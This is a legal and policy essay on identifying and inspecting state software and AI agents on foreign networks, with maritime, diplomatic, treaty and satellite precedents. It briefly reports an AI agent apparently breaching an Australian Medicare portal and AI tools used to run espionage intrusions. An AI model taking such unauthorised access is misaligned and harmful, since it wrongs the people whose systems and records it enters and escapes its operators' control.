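A network defender cannot identify a software agent by sight, as one might a ship. According to Haataja, investigators now rely on an intruder's methods, its servers and its apparent intent, and a register of software agents could add to this evidence. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a treaty could list the registered model families, or individual copies, that it covers. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem to mark medical and humanitarian systems online as protected in war. The emblem is a closer precedent than a ship's flag because it would show protected status as well as identity.

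The table compares identifiers that a government's agent might carry or leave behind.

| Identifier | What it proves | How it can be forged or misused |
|---|---|---|
| A name the agent gives | Nothing by itself | Anyone can copy it |
| An internet address that belongs to a government | The traffic came through that network | An intruder can relay traffic through it |
| A digital signature | Someone with the government's secret key signed the message | A thief can steal the key, or a hijacker can make the agent sign |
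| An entry in a register | A state listed an agent with these details | Another program can quote the same entry |
| Attestation (evidence from hardware about which software it is running) | What the software is, though not who is giving it orders | An attacker can extract keys from the chip or exploit a flaw in it |
| Methods, servers and apparent intent | Who the operator probably is | Another group can imitate them |

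A digital signature is probably the most useful of these. The government publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret, and the defender uses the published key to check that the secret one produced the signature. The signed message must include the time and the intended recipient, or an attacker could record it and send it again elsewhere. A valid signature shows whose agent it is, but not whether the agent is on non-commercial service or whether its task is lawful.

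An intelligence service will not want its agents to sign anything, so a missing signature does not prove that no state is involved. A government could keep an agent's identity secret and still prepare to prove ownership later. Before the mission, it would write a record describing the agent, add a long random number, and publish a hash of the result, which is a short code that does not reveal the contents. If someone caught the agent, the government could disclose the record, and anyone could check that it matched the hash. A match would show that the government had described the agent before the capture, which would make it much harder to falsely claim someone else's agent afterwards. The same method would work for a drone, but it would not help whoever first finds the system, because the government would disclose the record only after deciding to claim the system.

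## AI agents and other state software on foreign networks

The model that makes an AI agent's decisions may run in one country and the program that carries them out in another. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described a simple case involving malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. The malware sent written requests to a Chinese-made language model on an American company's platform, then ran the returned commands on the victims' computers.

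Anthropic described a more independent system that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. No government has claimed either operation, so nobody has had to decide whether immunity covered the software.

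### Protection through the platform

The fullest attempt to apply existing international law to computer operations is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of legal experts wrote at CCDCOE's invitation. Jensen (2018), one of the experts, writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that the whole group had to agree on each rule and that the commentary records their disagreements. The manual is not a treaty and expresses only the experts' opinions, although more than 50 states took part in meetings to review the draft.

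Rule 5 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on sovereign immunity, continues Rule 4 of the first edition, Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). If a platform such as a warship has sovereign immunity, another state violates the owner's sovereignty by interfering with the computer equipment aboard, wherever the platform is. The rule protects an AI agent only because it runs on that equipment, and a copy sent from the ship to a computer ashore is no longer on the protected equipment.

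Rule 12 bars a state from using its police or courts against people or computer equipment that have immunity under international law, but other law determines which ones have it. Under Rule 11, a state may enforce its law abroad only with the other state's consent or specific authority under international law. Jensen reports that all the experts agreed that a state has full jurisdiction over data located in its territory. When immunity doesn't apply, the location of a copy therefore usually matters more than its owner's nationality.

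### One agent in five places

Suppose an intelligence service uses an AI agent to monitor a foreign ministry. The ministry's government notices and wants to read the agent's code, its instructions and whatever it has collected. What that government may do depends on where the agent runs.

When a state runs an agent on a government server at home, it has full authority there. The target state can ask to see the agent and can study the traffic that reaches its own ministry. If the target state's police copied the server remotely, they would be enforcing their law abroad without consent. States disagree about whether its spies may copy the server. The Tallinn Manual treats a state as acting within its own territory when it opens data meant to be available there, even behind a password. If the agent has an interface for users in the target state, officials there may question it as any other user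 can.

If the agent's server is on a warship, Rule 5 also applies, so the owner no longer relies on territorial sovereignty alone. Shutting down the server would plainly be interference. Secretly copying its files is a less clear case, but a boarding party that only read the ship's logbook would violate the ship's immunity, and there is no good reason to treat reading the files remotely any differently. The target state may still record the signals that leave the ship and examine anything the agent has left on the ministry's computers.

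A state's AI agent has its strongest protection in an embassy, under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. Under Article 22, officials of the host state may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent or search the property inside. Article 24, quoted in CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, makes the mission's archives and documents inviolable at any time and "wherever they may be". A backup of the embassy's files on a computer elsewhere should therefore also be protected.

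The convention does not define archives. A related 1963 treaty on consulates includes tapes, ciphers and codes in its definition, which suggests that the term is not limited to paper. An agent's logs and memory are surely documents. Its program is harder to classify, because archives are not normally used to break into ministries' networks. But the host could hardly inspect the program without also reading the records stored with it.

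The agent's code might leak onto the internet. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data lose their inviolability once public, because they are no longer confidential in fact. Others reply that the phrase "wherever they may be" includes the public domain. CCDCOE regards the question as unsettled. The first view is more practical, since it makes little sense to forbid one government to read what everyone else can download.

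An embassy may not lawfully use its premises to attack the host. If it does, the host's usual remedies are to expel diplomats or break off relations, and the convention contains no exception that lets the host search the building. The Tallinn experts mentioned the view that an embassy's inviolability is absolute, but, according to Jensen, none of them held it. Their position leaves the host some room to act in an emergency. But this reasoning is hard to extend to an ordinary inspection, because the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility require a state to respect diplomatic premises and archives even when retaliating for an earlier wrong.

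An agent running on a commercial cloud in a third state has much less protection. The third state has jurisdiction over data on its territory and can order the cloud company to hand them over. The state that owns the agent could argue that its code is state property, as the United States argues about its drones, but this argument is weaker when the code runs on a rented server. The server belongs to a company, and the third state may not know that a foreign government is using it, in which case it can hardly have consented to an exemption.

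The cloud company hosting a state's software can often inspect it too. Immunity restrains states, whereas a company's right to inspect depends mainly on its contract and local law. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service, and it then closed their accounts. The company's home government may also get access. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, American providers must hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even if the server is abroad.

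The target state usually has to ask one of these others for help. Under Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual, a state must exercise due diligence to stop others from using its territory for operations that seriously harm another state's rights. But this duty begins only when the state knows or should know of the harm, and the state does not have to monitor its networks to find out. Jensen points out that a victim may have to suffer enough damage to trace an attack before any state has to act.

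When a foreign state's code is inside the ministry's own network, the target state may examine it freely, because the computers are its own. The nearest precedent is the foreign army in *The Schooner Exchange*, which gains no immunity if it marches in without permission. If the owner again argued that its code is state property, it would be claiming a right to leave a secret program in another government's computers and forbid that government to read it. No state appears to have claimed such a right.

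| Where the agent runs | Who may open it without the owner's consent | Main source of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Government server at home | No foreign police; states disagree about foreign spies | Territorial sovereignty |
| Warship | No foreign state in peacetime | Sovereign immunity |
| Embassy | No foreign state | Vienna Convention |
| Commercial cloud in a third state | The third state and often the cloud company | Possibly immunity of state property |
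| Target state's network | The target state and any experts it invites | None that states have recognised |

### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A government can get more legal protection for its systems abroad by making a treaty with the host country. Estonia did this in 2017 for a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important state registers in case it cannot use its servers at home. It was doubtful that the Vienna Convention would apply, because no diplomats work there, so the two governments agreed on similar protection. The premises are inviolable, and Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021.

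This puts Marshall's idea of consent in writing. It works because Luxembourg knows who owns the servers and roughly what they are for. A state that finds an unknown agent on a rented machine lacks that information. The agreement covers information systems as well as data, so it may also cover an AI agent that keeps the registers running.

If an agent attacked a third country from the same room, two of Luxembourg's duties would conflict. Once Luxembourg learned of the attack, it would have to take feasible steps to stop it, but it has promised not to enter the room. Its best option would probably be to cut the connection and ask Estonia for an explanation. A future agreement of this kind could avoid the problem by listing the software the guest state may run.

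### What governments do with foreign malware

States have long experience with the fifth location, because foreign spyware regularly turns up on their computers. They take it apart and often publish the results, as security companies did with Stuxnet in 2010. Since 2018, U.S. Cyber Command has posted samples of foreign malware on VirusTotal, a public site where anyone can check suspicious files. In 2022, China's national virus emergency centre published an account of tools that it said the U.S. National Security Agency had used against a Chinese university.

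Governments also disable such software. In May 2023 the United States and its allies published a detailed description of Snake, a spying tool they attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service. A court had allowed the FBI to send infected computers in the United States a command that made Snake overwrite parts of itself. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted another program, PlugX, from about 4,200 American computers. The department said hackers working for China had installed it.

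No government is known to have protested that any of this violated its sovereign immunity. The lack of protest is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that protested would in effect admit the software was its own. Still, rival governments openly do the same to each other's software, and none of them acts as if it needs an excuse. Their practice here is far more consistent than their practice with captured drones.

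The same reasoning should apply to an AI agent that has installed itself on a foreign network. Its ability to choose its own actions makes inspection more urgent, because investigators cannot assume that it will keep behaving as it has so far. That ability does not make its presence on the network any more legitimate.

### Entering a foreign government's server

Investigators often find that the code on their own machines is only a small part of the system, and the model and its instructions are on a server in the owner's country. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05* examines a similar problem. In the scenario, a state suffers a series of cyber operations, enters its adversary's networks without consent to investigate, and discovers that the adversary's military took part in some of the operations.

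Lawyers disagree about whether the entry itself is unlawful. Chatham House, a British research institute, distinguishes two views. On the first, sovereignty is a background principle, and a cyber operation breaks international law only if it violates a more specific rule, such as the ban on intervention. Intervention means coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. On the second view, sovereignty is itself a rule, and a state can violate it without coercing anyone.

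The United Kingdom takes the first view. Jeremy Wright, then its attorney general, said in May 2018 that current international law had no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. That ban covers coercion, and reading files is not coercive. In the British government's view, therefore, a British agency that secretly copied an AI agent from a foreign ministry's server would not breach that state's sovereignty as a matter of law. By the same reasoning, Britain could not claim a breach of its own sovereignty if a foreign state's AI agent secretly read files in London.

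France takes the opposite position. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, it regards "any unauthorised penetration" of a state's systems by another state as a breach. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed the Tallinn Manual's position, which lies between the two. It treats sovereignty as a legal rule, but whether an intrusion breaches that rule depends on what the intruder did, such as causing damage or taking over functions that belong to the other government. Silent copying causes no damage, but gathering evidence for a prosecution is a government function, so under this test police may be more likely than spies to commit a breach by copying the same files.

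Most of the Tallinn experts thought that cyber espionage violates a state's sovereignty if the spy is physically in that state. Jensen doubts that one rule fits every setting. He points out that states outlaw spying in their domestic law but have not treated it as a violation of sovereignty in itself, and that they apply sovereignty differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

In practice, intelligence services enter each other's systems. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched the group at work, including through a security camera. The Netherlands later endorsed the Tallinn approach. The operation is compatible with that approach if watching causes no damage, but would be hard to reconcile with France's test.

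A state that accepts the stricter view can still try to justify entering the server as a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make the wrongdoer stop. But the state must know who injured it before it may respond, and it wants to enter the server partly to find out. If it guesses wrong, the entry is unlawful. It also cannot take countermeasures against a government over the acts of private hackers for whom that government is not responsible.

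Under the British position, a server's protection from silent copying oddly depends on which of the five locations it is in. No rule of sovereignty protects it in a foreign capital, but immunity applies separately on a warship or in an embassy. Immunity in cyberspace therefore matters more for states that share the British view than it does for France.

### *Kingdom of Bahrain v Shehabi*

In July 2026 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two that Bahrain was not immune from a claim by two exiles who said it had spied on their computers. The court took a stricter position on hacking from abroad than the British government had earlier, although it was deciding a different question. WilmerHale's *UK Supreme Court Holds That Foreign States Carrying Out Spyware and Hacking* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the decision controversial.

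Saeed Shehabi is a journalist and a leader of the Bahraini opposition who has lived in Britain since 1973. Moosa Mohammed is a photographer and activist who arrived in 2006. Bahrain denies their allegations, but the court had to assume they were true to decide on immunity. On that assumption, people acting for Bahrain infected both men's computers with spyware called FinSpy from about September 2011. The operators were probably outside Britain and used a control server in Bahrain. They could copy files, intercept messages and switch on the computers' cameras and microphones. The men learned of this around August 2014, and both suffered psychiatric injury.

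Under section 5 of the State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state is not immune from claims over death, personal injury or damage to tangible property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain argued that this covers only the act that sets events in motion, or only cases where every relevant act occurs in the UK. By the end, it mainly argued that the person responsible must be in the UK at the time.

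Lloyd-Jones, Hamblen and Simler (2026), in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*, rejected all three arguments. Section 5 requires "an act" in the country, not every act. It does not mention the presence of the person who acted, although the 1972 European Convention on State Immunity and the 2004 United Nations convention both do. The judges inferred that "act" does not itself imply presence, because otherwise those treaties would not have needed to require it separately. They concluded that an act can be done by "mechanical, electrical or other automated or remote means".

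The claimants had listed ten kinds of act that took place on or through their computers in Britain, including installing the spyware, storing what it gathered and recording keystrokes. The majority compared these acts to filming by a person in Britain who follows a foreign official's orders while the official watches from abroad. The filming would clearly take place in Britain, and the majority thought it should make no difference that a program did the work instead.

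The majority drew the same comparison with drones. A foreign state that causes an explosion in Britain infringes British sovereignty just as much by using "a drone remotely controlled from abroad" as by using agents on the spot. Bahrain accepted that a state has no immunity when agents in Britain commit a murder on its orders, as in the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko. But under Bahrain's argument, the state would be immune if an official abroad used a drone to plant a bomb, a distinction the majority considered arbitrary.

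Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the majority had confused an act with its effects, because people can act only where they are. If someone on the Scottish bank of the River Tweed shoots a person on the English bank, the shooting takes place in Scotland and the injury in England. In the same way, an operator who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if a camera in London switches on as a result. He accepted that the drone examples were well made but thought that relying on them meant reading a 1978 law with hindsight.

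Leggatt's strongest point concerns international law. Neither side could find a case from any country in which a court had denied immunity when the foreign agent was outside that country. He concluded that letting the claim proceed would put the United Kingdom in breach of both the European convention and customary law. The majority answered that Britain could reasonably have thought such an exception lawful when it passed the act, and did not decide what customary law now requires. That answer supports their reading of the statute, but it does not show that other states accept the exception.

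Lord Burrows agreed with Leggatt and added ten reasons of his own. The main one was a presumption that when Parliament passes a law to implement a treaty, it means to comply with that treaty. He found section 5 ambiguous enough for the presumption to apply, and thought that any change should come from Parliament. He also wrote that drones and the internet did not exist in 1978, which might explain why nobody mentioned presence. He was not quite right about drones, since the United States had flown thousands of uncrewed reconnaissance missions over Vietnam. But legislators were thinking about road accidents involving embassy cars, and few can have had such aircraft in mind.

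Burrows also worried about cases with only a trivial connection to Britain. He imagined a foreign state hacking a French resident's laptop while she changes planes at a British airport. She learns of the hack at home in France and falls ill there. Under the majority's reading, she could apparently sue in London.

The majority's test is easier to apply to AI agents. A court can ask where the software acted, even if the agent chose its target weeks after its operators last instructed it. Under Leggatt's test, the court would have to find a human act behind each step, and the only one might be the launch. The state would then be immune in every country except the one where someone launched the agent. But under the majority's test, a state whose agent works through computers in 20 countries may face lawsuits in all of them, if their laws resemble Britain's.

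The majority also wrote that hacking of this kind, if proved, would be an exercise of sovereign power "in breach of international law". This is hard to reconcile with the government's position that no specific rule of sovereignty applies in cyberspace. The court was not asked to settle that dispute, and the case involved harassment and injuries. Still, a state accused of breaching sovereignty by entering British computers can no longer assume that British judges will share the attorney general's doubts about whether such a rule exists.

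### *Doe v. Ethiopia*

An American court had reached the opposite result in 2017 in a case about the same spyware. The claimant, who used the name Kidane, was born in Ethiopia, received asylum in the United States in the early 1990s and lived in Maryland. He said he opened an email attachment that installed FinSpy, which recorded activity on his computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia.

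The American law on state immunity has an exception for injuries "occurring in the United States". In *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, Judge Henderson wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the entire tort must occur in the United States, including the act that leads to the injury. Ethiopia's alleged intent to spy and the program itself both originated abroad, and the infected email was first sent from outside the country. Ethiopia was therefore immune, even though the program finished installing in Maryland.

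Henderson distinguished a 1980 case in which Chilean agents had allegedly built, planted and set off a car bomb in Washington, because everything needed for that claim had happened in the United States. It is less clear how her rule would apply to a bomb that arrives by drone. The same appeals court had suggested that a package of anthrax sent from abroad inflicts its injury entirely in the United States, but Henderson treated that remark as not binding. A later American statute removes immunity for some terrorist attacks wherever they were planned, so bombing victims might have another way to sue, though spyware victims usually would not.

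The two courts differ partly because the American statute refers to "the tortious act" and the British one to "an act". Neither the majority nor the dissenters in London adopted the American rule. *U.K. Supreme Court Opens Door for Spyware Victims to Sue Foreign States* (Anstis, Krapiva and Pundyk, 2026) describes a third approach, from the European Court of Human Rights. In a case against Britain, that court held that surveillance of people abroad took place in Britain, where the intelligence agencies intercepted and searched the messages. This helped the victims because the court was deciding whether Britain owed them any human rights duties, but the same reasoning would have defeated the claimants in *Shehabi*.

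### Lawsuits and dissection

Both cases concern immunity from suit, and a state can be immune from a lawsuit over a program even if anyone who finds the program may lawfully take it apart. Kidane lost his case, but that did not make it wrong to examine the spyware on his own computer. Shehabi's victory does not entitle him or the British police to open the control server in Bahrain.

Dissecting spyware may still decide whether a lawsuit succeeds. Anstis and colleagues describe the claim of Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London, whose experts showed that Pegasus, another spyware program, had infected his phones. Saudi Arabia stopped taking part after the court rejected its claim of immunity, and in 2026 the High Court awarded him about £100,000 for psychiatric injury and more than £2.5 million for lost earnings. Saudi Arabia did not contest the evidence, so the case does not show how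 well such evidence would hold up if a state fought it with determination. Shehabi and Mohammed still have to prove that Bahrain was responsible and that the spying caused their injuries.

Section 5 also leaves out much of the harm an AI agent is likely to do. It covers injury and damage to physical things, but not financial loss or stolen data alone. Leggatt thought it unprincipled that a state might have to pay for one person's psychiatric illness but be immune after causing huge financial losses with the same technique. His criticism is fair, though it is also a reason for Parliament to widen the exception.

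### A company's agent in an Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI is a private company, so its agent had no sovereign immunity. Australia could examine the traces on its own portal without permission, and could have done the same if the agent had belonged to a foreign government. Australian courts and regulators can also order a company to produce records and fine it if it refuses, whereas they cannot fine a foreign state for refusing. However, they may struggle to enforce such orders against a firm based abroad.

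Australia's Foreign States Immunities Act 1985 has an exception to immunity much like the British one, limited to death, personal injury and damage to tangible property. If a company's agent exposed someone's records, that person could at least try to sue the company for breach of privacy, but if a foreign intelligence service had run the agent, the same claim would probably fail at the start unless the person had also been injured.

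## What can be checked without boarding

Australia could study the traces that OpenAI's agent left because they were on an Australian portal. Similarly, a navy can record what a foreign state's craft shows, transmits or leaves behind, even though immunity bars it from boarding, as long as the observers are lawfully present and do not get in the way. On the high seas, a warship may follow a foreign drone for days and photograph it if it keeps a safe distance.

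| Means | What it can reveal | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes and cameras | Size, markings, visible sensors and weapons | Darkness, covers, false markings |
| Radar and sonar | Position, course and speed, sometimes the type of craft | Small size, quiet engines |
| Radio receivers | When a craft transmits, and the content if it is not encrypted | Encryption, radio silence |
| Radiation detectors | Nuclear material at short range | Distance, shielding |
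| Network logs | The timing, volume and apparent origin of traffic | Encryption, relays |

Most of these methods only receive signals that reach the observer. Radar and sonar send out energy, but ships routinely use them near each other. Stronger methods are harder to describe as observation. *Detecting Nuclear Warheads* (Fetter, Frolov et al., 1990) states that high-energy X-rays could show the dense core of any nuclear warhead inside a missile canister. Such a beam might injure a ship's crew or damage a drone's electronics, and the owner could reasonably call that tampering.

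### The Soviet submarine U-137

On the evening of 27 October 1981, a Soviet submarine numbered 137 ran aground near Karlskrona, one of Sweden's main naval bases. It was in Swedish internal waters, inside a closed military area, and the Soviet Union had not asked permission to enter. The commander said his compasses had failed.

*Das sowjetische U-Boot 137 in schwedischen Hoheitsgewässern* (Berg 1982) reports that the commander refused to leave his vessel and protested against interference in a submarine's internal affairs. The Soviet Union wanted to send its own salvage ships, but Sweden refused and would not free the submarine until Swedish officers had questioned the commander. *Foreign Warships and Immunity for Espionage* (Delupis 1984) recounts that the Soviet Union accepted this in a formal agreement. The agreement promised the Soviet officers personal immunity. Swedish officers then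 questioned the commander with two Soviet diplomats present, and inspected the submarine.

Berg argued that Sweden had not needed this consent. Like Marshall in *The Schooner Exchange*, he based a visiting warship's immunity on the host's consent, which an intruder lacks. He added that if the host could only send intruders away, they could spy without risk and, if caught, take home what they had learned. But after North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, in 1968, the United States had said that a coastal state should do no more than escort a foreign naval vessel out of its territorial waters. Berg's point about risk is persuasive, and it is stronger for a drone, which has no crew to endanger. Sweden's chief prosecutor, however, thought the crew were immune and dropped the idea of charging the commander with espionage.

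Westerlund (1982) reports in *Whiskey on the Rocks* that during the agreed inspection of the submarine, sailors with machine pistols kept the Swedish officer out of the forward torpedo room. Swedish scientists examined that part of the submarine from outside.

They first approached at night in a small boat with hand-held instruments. The detector picked up weak gamma rays, a penetrating form of radiation, from a point about a metre behind one of the torpedo openings. When they moved the detector about a metre, the signal faded into the natural background. According to Westerlund, the submarine's crew noticed them after about a quarter of an hour and aimed searchlights and guns at them, so they withdrew.

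The second attempt was better hidden. Hellborg, one of the physicists who took part, describes it in *Sovjetisk ubåt U*. A Swedish coastguard vessel usually lay beside the submarine and left twice a day to fetch fresh water and drop off rubbish. During one of these trips, the scientists loaded a more sensitive detector and set it up in a bunk below deck, using mattresses and blankets to raise it to the right height. Even the coastguard crew thought the scientists were there to intercept radio signals. The detector was half a metre from the submarine's hull.

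The measurement began at 1:50 a.m. on 2 November. Within half an hour it showed gamma rays at two energies, 1001.0 and 766.6 kiloelectronvolts, which together identify uranium-238. The scientists estimated that there were kilograms of it and calculated that the weapon would be about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

Sweden's military concluded that there was "no other explanation" than nuclear charges, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet sub. was spying*. The radiation alone did not prove this. Nuclear warheads can contain uranium-238, but so can some ordinary ammunition, and the first measurement had not detected the neutrons that would have pointed to plutonium. The location near the torpedo tubes and the presence of armed guards made the conclusion much stronger. So did the Soviet reply that the submarine carried "the necessary weapons and ammunition" like any naval vessel at sea, quoted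 in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear warheads on Soviet sub in Sweden*. The submarine's commander later supported the Swedish conclusion by saying that he had orders to blow up the submarine along with its nuclear torpedoes. Zubko and Litovkin discuss his statement in the *Izvestiya* article *On Claims of Commander of Submarine Grounded Off Sweden in 1981*.

The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that the evidence came from experts who had boarded the submarine, but Hellborg's and Berg's accounts both contradict this. The difference matters legally because Sweden needed Soviet consent or Berg's theory to search the submarine, but it needed neither to run a detector on its own vessel in its own waters.

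The uranium is no longer in serious doubt, but the purpose of the voyage still is, even though Swedish officers boarded the submarine and questioned its commander. The government ruled out a navigational error as the main cause, partly because a vessel without a compass could hardly have got so far through the rocks. Michael Fredholm, a former employee of Sweden's signals intelligence agency, has since questioned the official interpretation after studying declassified documents, according to Militarnyi's *Sweden Releases Classified Documents on the 1981 Incident Involving the Soviet Submarine*.

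### The Black Sea experiment

In 1989 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure one of its warheads. The two governments had been arguing about whether to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. Nuclear and conventional versions often look identical, and critics said nobody could verify a limit. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged a test. Cochran, who organised the American side, writes in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly overruled the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory to make the warhead available.

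On 5 July the cruiser *Slava* was anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile in a launch tube. The American team placed a gamma-ray detector on the tube, about 73 centimetres from the warhead. The detector used a cooled germanium crystal to measure the energy of each gamma ray. Each gamma-emitting isotope has characteristic energies, so the pattern can identify the material. A KGB officer was there to enforce a ten-minute limit, but the team collected about 24 minutes of data by also recording during set-up and calibration.

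In *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (1990), Fetter, Cochran and colleagues reported 393 gamma rays a second on the tube holding the warhead, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. They identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. They calculated that a ten-minute measurement would have been enough to identify both from four metres above the warhead. From the side of the tube, the limit for uranium-235 was only 1.5 metres.

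The Soviet scientists' method had a longer range. Their helicopters carried detectors for the neutrons emitted by plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, required a signal to exceed the background by three standard deviations, so that chance would rarely produce a false alarm.

| Instrument | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
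| American germanium detector | 0.73 metres | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detector on a helicopter | About 30 metres | Located the warhead; signal nearly three times the threshold |
| Soviet neutron detector on a second helicopter | About 80 metres | Located the warhead; signal barely above the threshold |
| Soviet gamma-ray detector on a vessel alongside | Close to the ship | Could not separate the warhead from radioactivity in the ship's steel |
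| Soviet gamma-ray telescope on shore | Much farther away | Detected nothing |

Two other Soviet gamma-ray instruments and a third type added little to the American result. These results make it very hard to believe a Soviet academician's earlier claim that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away.

Belyaev and colleagues report that the helicopters had already done this without anyone's consent in 1978 and 1979, when the Soviet Navy flew them past American warships in the Mediterranean, including the aircraft carrier *America*, and detected nuclear weapons on some of the ships. The United States did not usually say which of its ships carried such weapons, so outsiders cannot check the claim. But it shows how much a navy might learn from a slow flight past an immune ship.

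The *Slava* experiment was fairly easy because the navy had not tried to hide the warhead. Fetter and colleagues calculated that a layer of tungsten inside the launch tube, which had a 12-centimetre gap around the missile, could have made the warhead undetectable from outside. Inspectors could have found the tungsten by looking into the tube or by testing whether gamma rays passed through it, but they would have needed access to the ship. The American and Soviet scientists agreed that warheads behind shielding or near a nuclear reactor would be extremely difficult to detect. Detecting nothing from outside is therefore weak evidence that a ship carries no nuclear weapons.

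The scientists disagreed about how much the measurement revealed. Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the warhead's design but couldn't, because too many designs fitted the data, with anything from three to six kilograms of plutonium. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed their conclusion that such data reveal no secrets. Cochran heard that American weapons designers had worked out the warhead's general type by comparing the data with a library of their own warheads. He thought this did no harm to Soviet security. An owner still has reason to worry, because an expert may learn more from a measurement than the people who took it. Fetter and colleagues suggested a detector that recorded only the few energies needed to answer the inspectors' question.

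The experiment did not lead to a treaty. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, told Cochran that one reason not to remove tactical nuclear weapons from ships was the lack of an effective way to verify their removal. Less than two years later, President George H. W. Bush removed them anyway, and Gorbachev made a similar pledge the following week.

### National technical means

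In arms control treaties, governments have promised to allow outside observation. "National technical means" is the diplomatic term for the satellites, radars, listening stations and other equipment that a state uses to monitor a treaty from outside the other side's territory. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on these to monitor the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences.

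Article XII of that treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, requires each side to use its technical means of verification in line with generally recognised principles of international law and forbids the other side to interfere with them. In effect, each government agreed not to interfere with the other's spy satellites as they photographed its missile bases. The parties also promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification, according to a summary by NTI, an American security organisation.

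The ban on interference covered only equipment that operated lawfully, so it would not have protected a spy plane over Soviet territory. The two sides also did not have to make their weapons easier to see. The companion agreement on offensive missiles did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices" (text reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021), so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

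The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's launchers by satellite, but to learn how a missile performed, they listened to its flight tests. A test missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel use, called telemetry, to its engineers. A foreign ship or ground station can often receive the signal, but outsiders cannot use it if it is encrypted. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but the treaty never entered into force, and the two sides disagreed about which measurements verification required. The START treaty of 1991 banned most encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over recordings, with information on how to read them. Its successor, New START, required only an exchange of data on up to five launches a year.

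The START rules on missile telemetry are probably the closest precedent for asking a state to reveal what is happening inside a machine while it operates. They suggest that governments may accept this if the data are limited, the exchange is mutual and both sides know what the data are for. But the rules applied to tests, and neither side agreed to broadcast readings from a missile on a real mission.

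The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to the reference entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. During the debate over New START, Krepon, an American arms control analyst, warned that shelving the treaty would further weaken the legal protection of monitoring satellites. New START entered into force and included the promise not to interfere with these satellites, but it expired in February 2026. No treaty now limits American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, so the satellites that watch those forces are no longer protected by a promise in such a treaty.

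### Satellites that inspect other satellites

Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty gives the registering state jurisdiction and control over a satellite, whether commercial or military. If a satellite or part of one comes down in another country, that country must return it, though it may first ask for identifying data. UNCLOS has no equivalent rule for a drone that washes ashore.

A foreign satellite that grabbed or disabled another would violate the owner's right to control it, but one that only approached and took photographs probably would not. The Outer Space Treaty sets no minimum distance. Article IX requires states to act with due regard for each other's interests. A state must consult others before any activity that it has reason to believe could cause harmful interference with theirs, and a state that fears such interference may request consultation. But the article does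 not oblige anyone to explain what a satellite is for, and states have made little formal use of it. The treaty opens installations on the Moon to visitors from other states but has no such rule for satellites in orbit.

The United States, Russia and China all have satellites that approach others. One American group, GSSAP, operates near geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. In early 2022 one of its satellites approached two new Chinese satellites. According to commercial trackers, the Chinese satellites went off in opposite directions, and one moved to where it could observe the American satellite in good light.

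A satellite in the right position may be able to intercept signals meant for another satellite nearby. In 2018, France accused Russia of espionage after a Russian satellite, Luch-Olymp, approached a French-Italian military communications satellite the year before. In September 2025, Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that two Russian satellites were following commercial satellites that the German armed forces use.

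Observers often can't tell what an approaching satellite is meant to do. In 2020 a Russian satellite that Russia described as an inspector followed an American reconnaissance satellite. That July it released an object at high speed near another Russian satellite. The United States called the release a weapons test, while Russia said it was an inspection. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. The same equipment could presumably tow someone else's working satellite.

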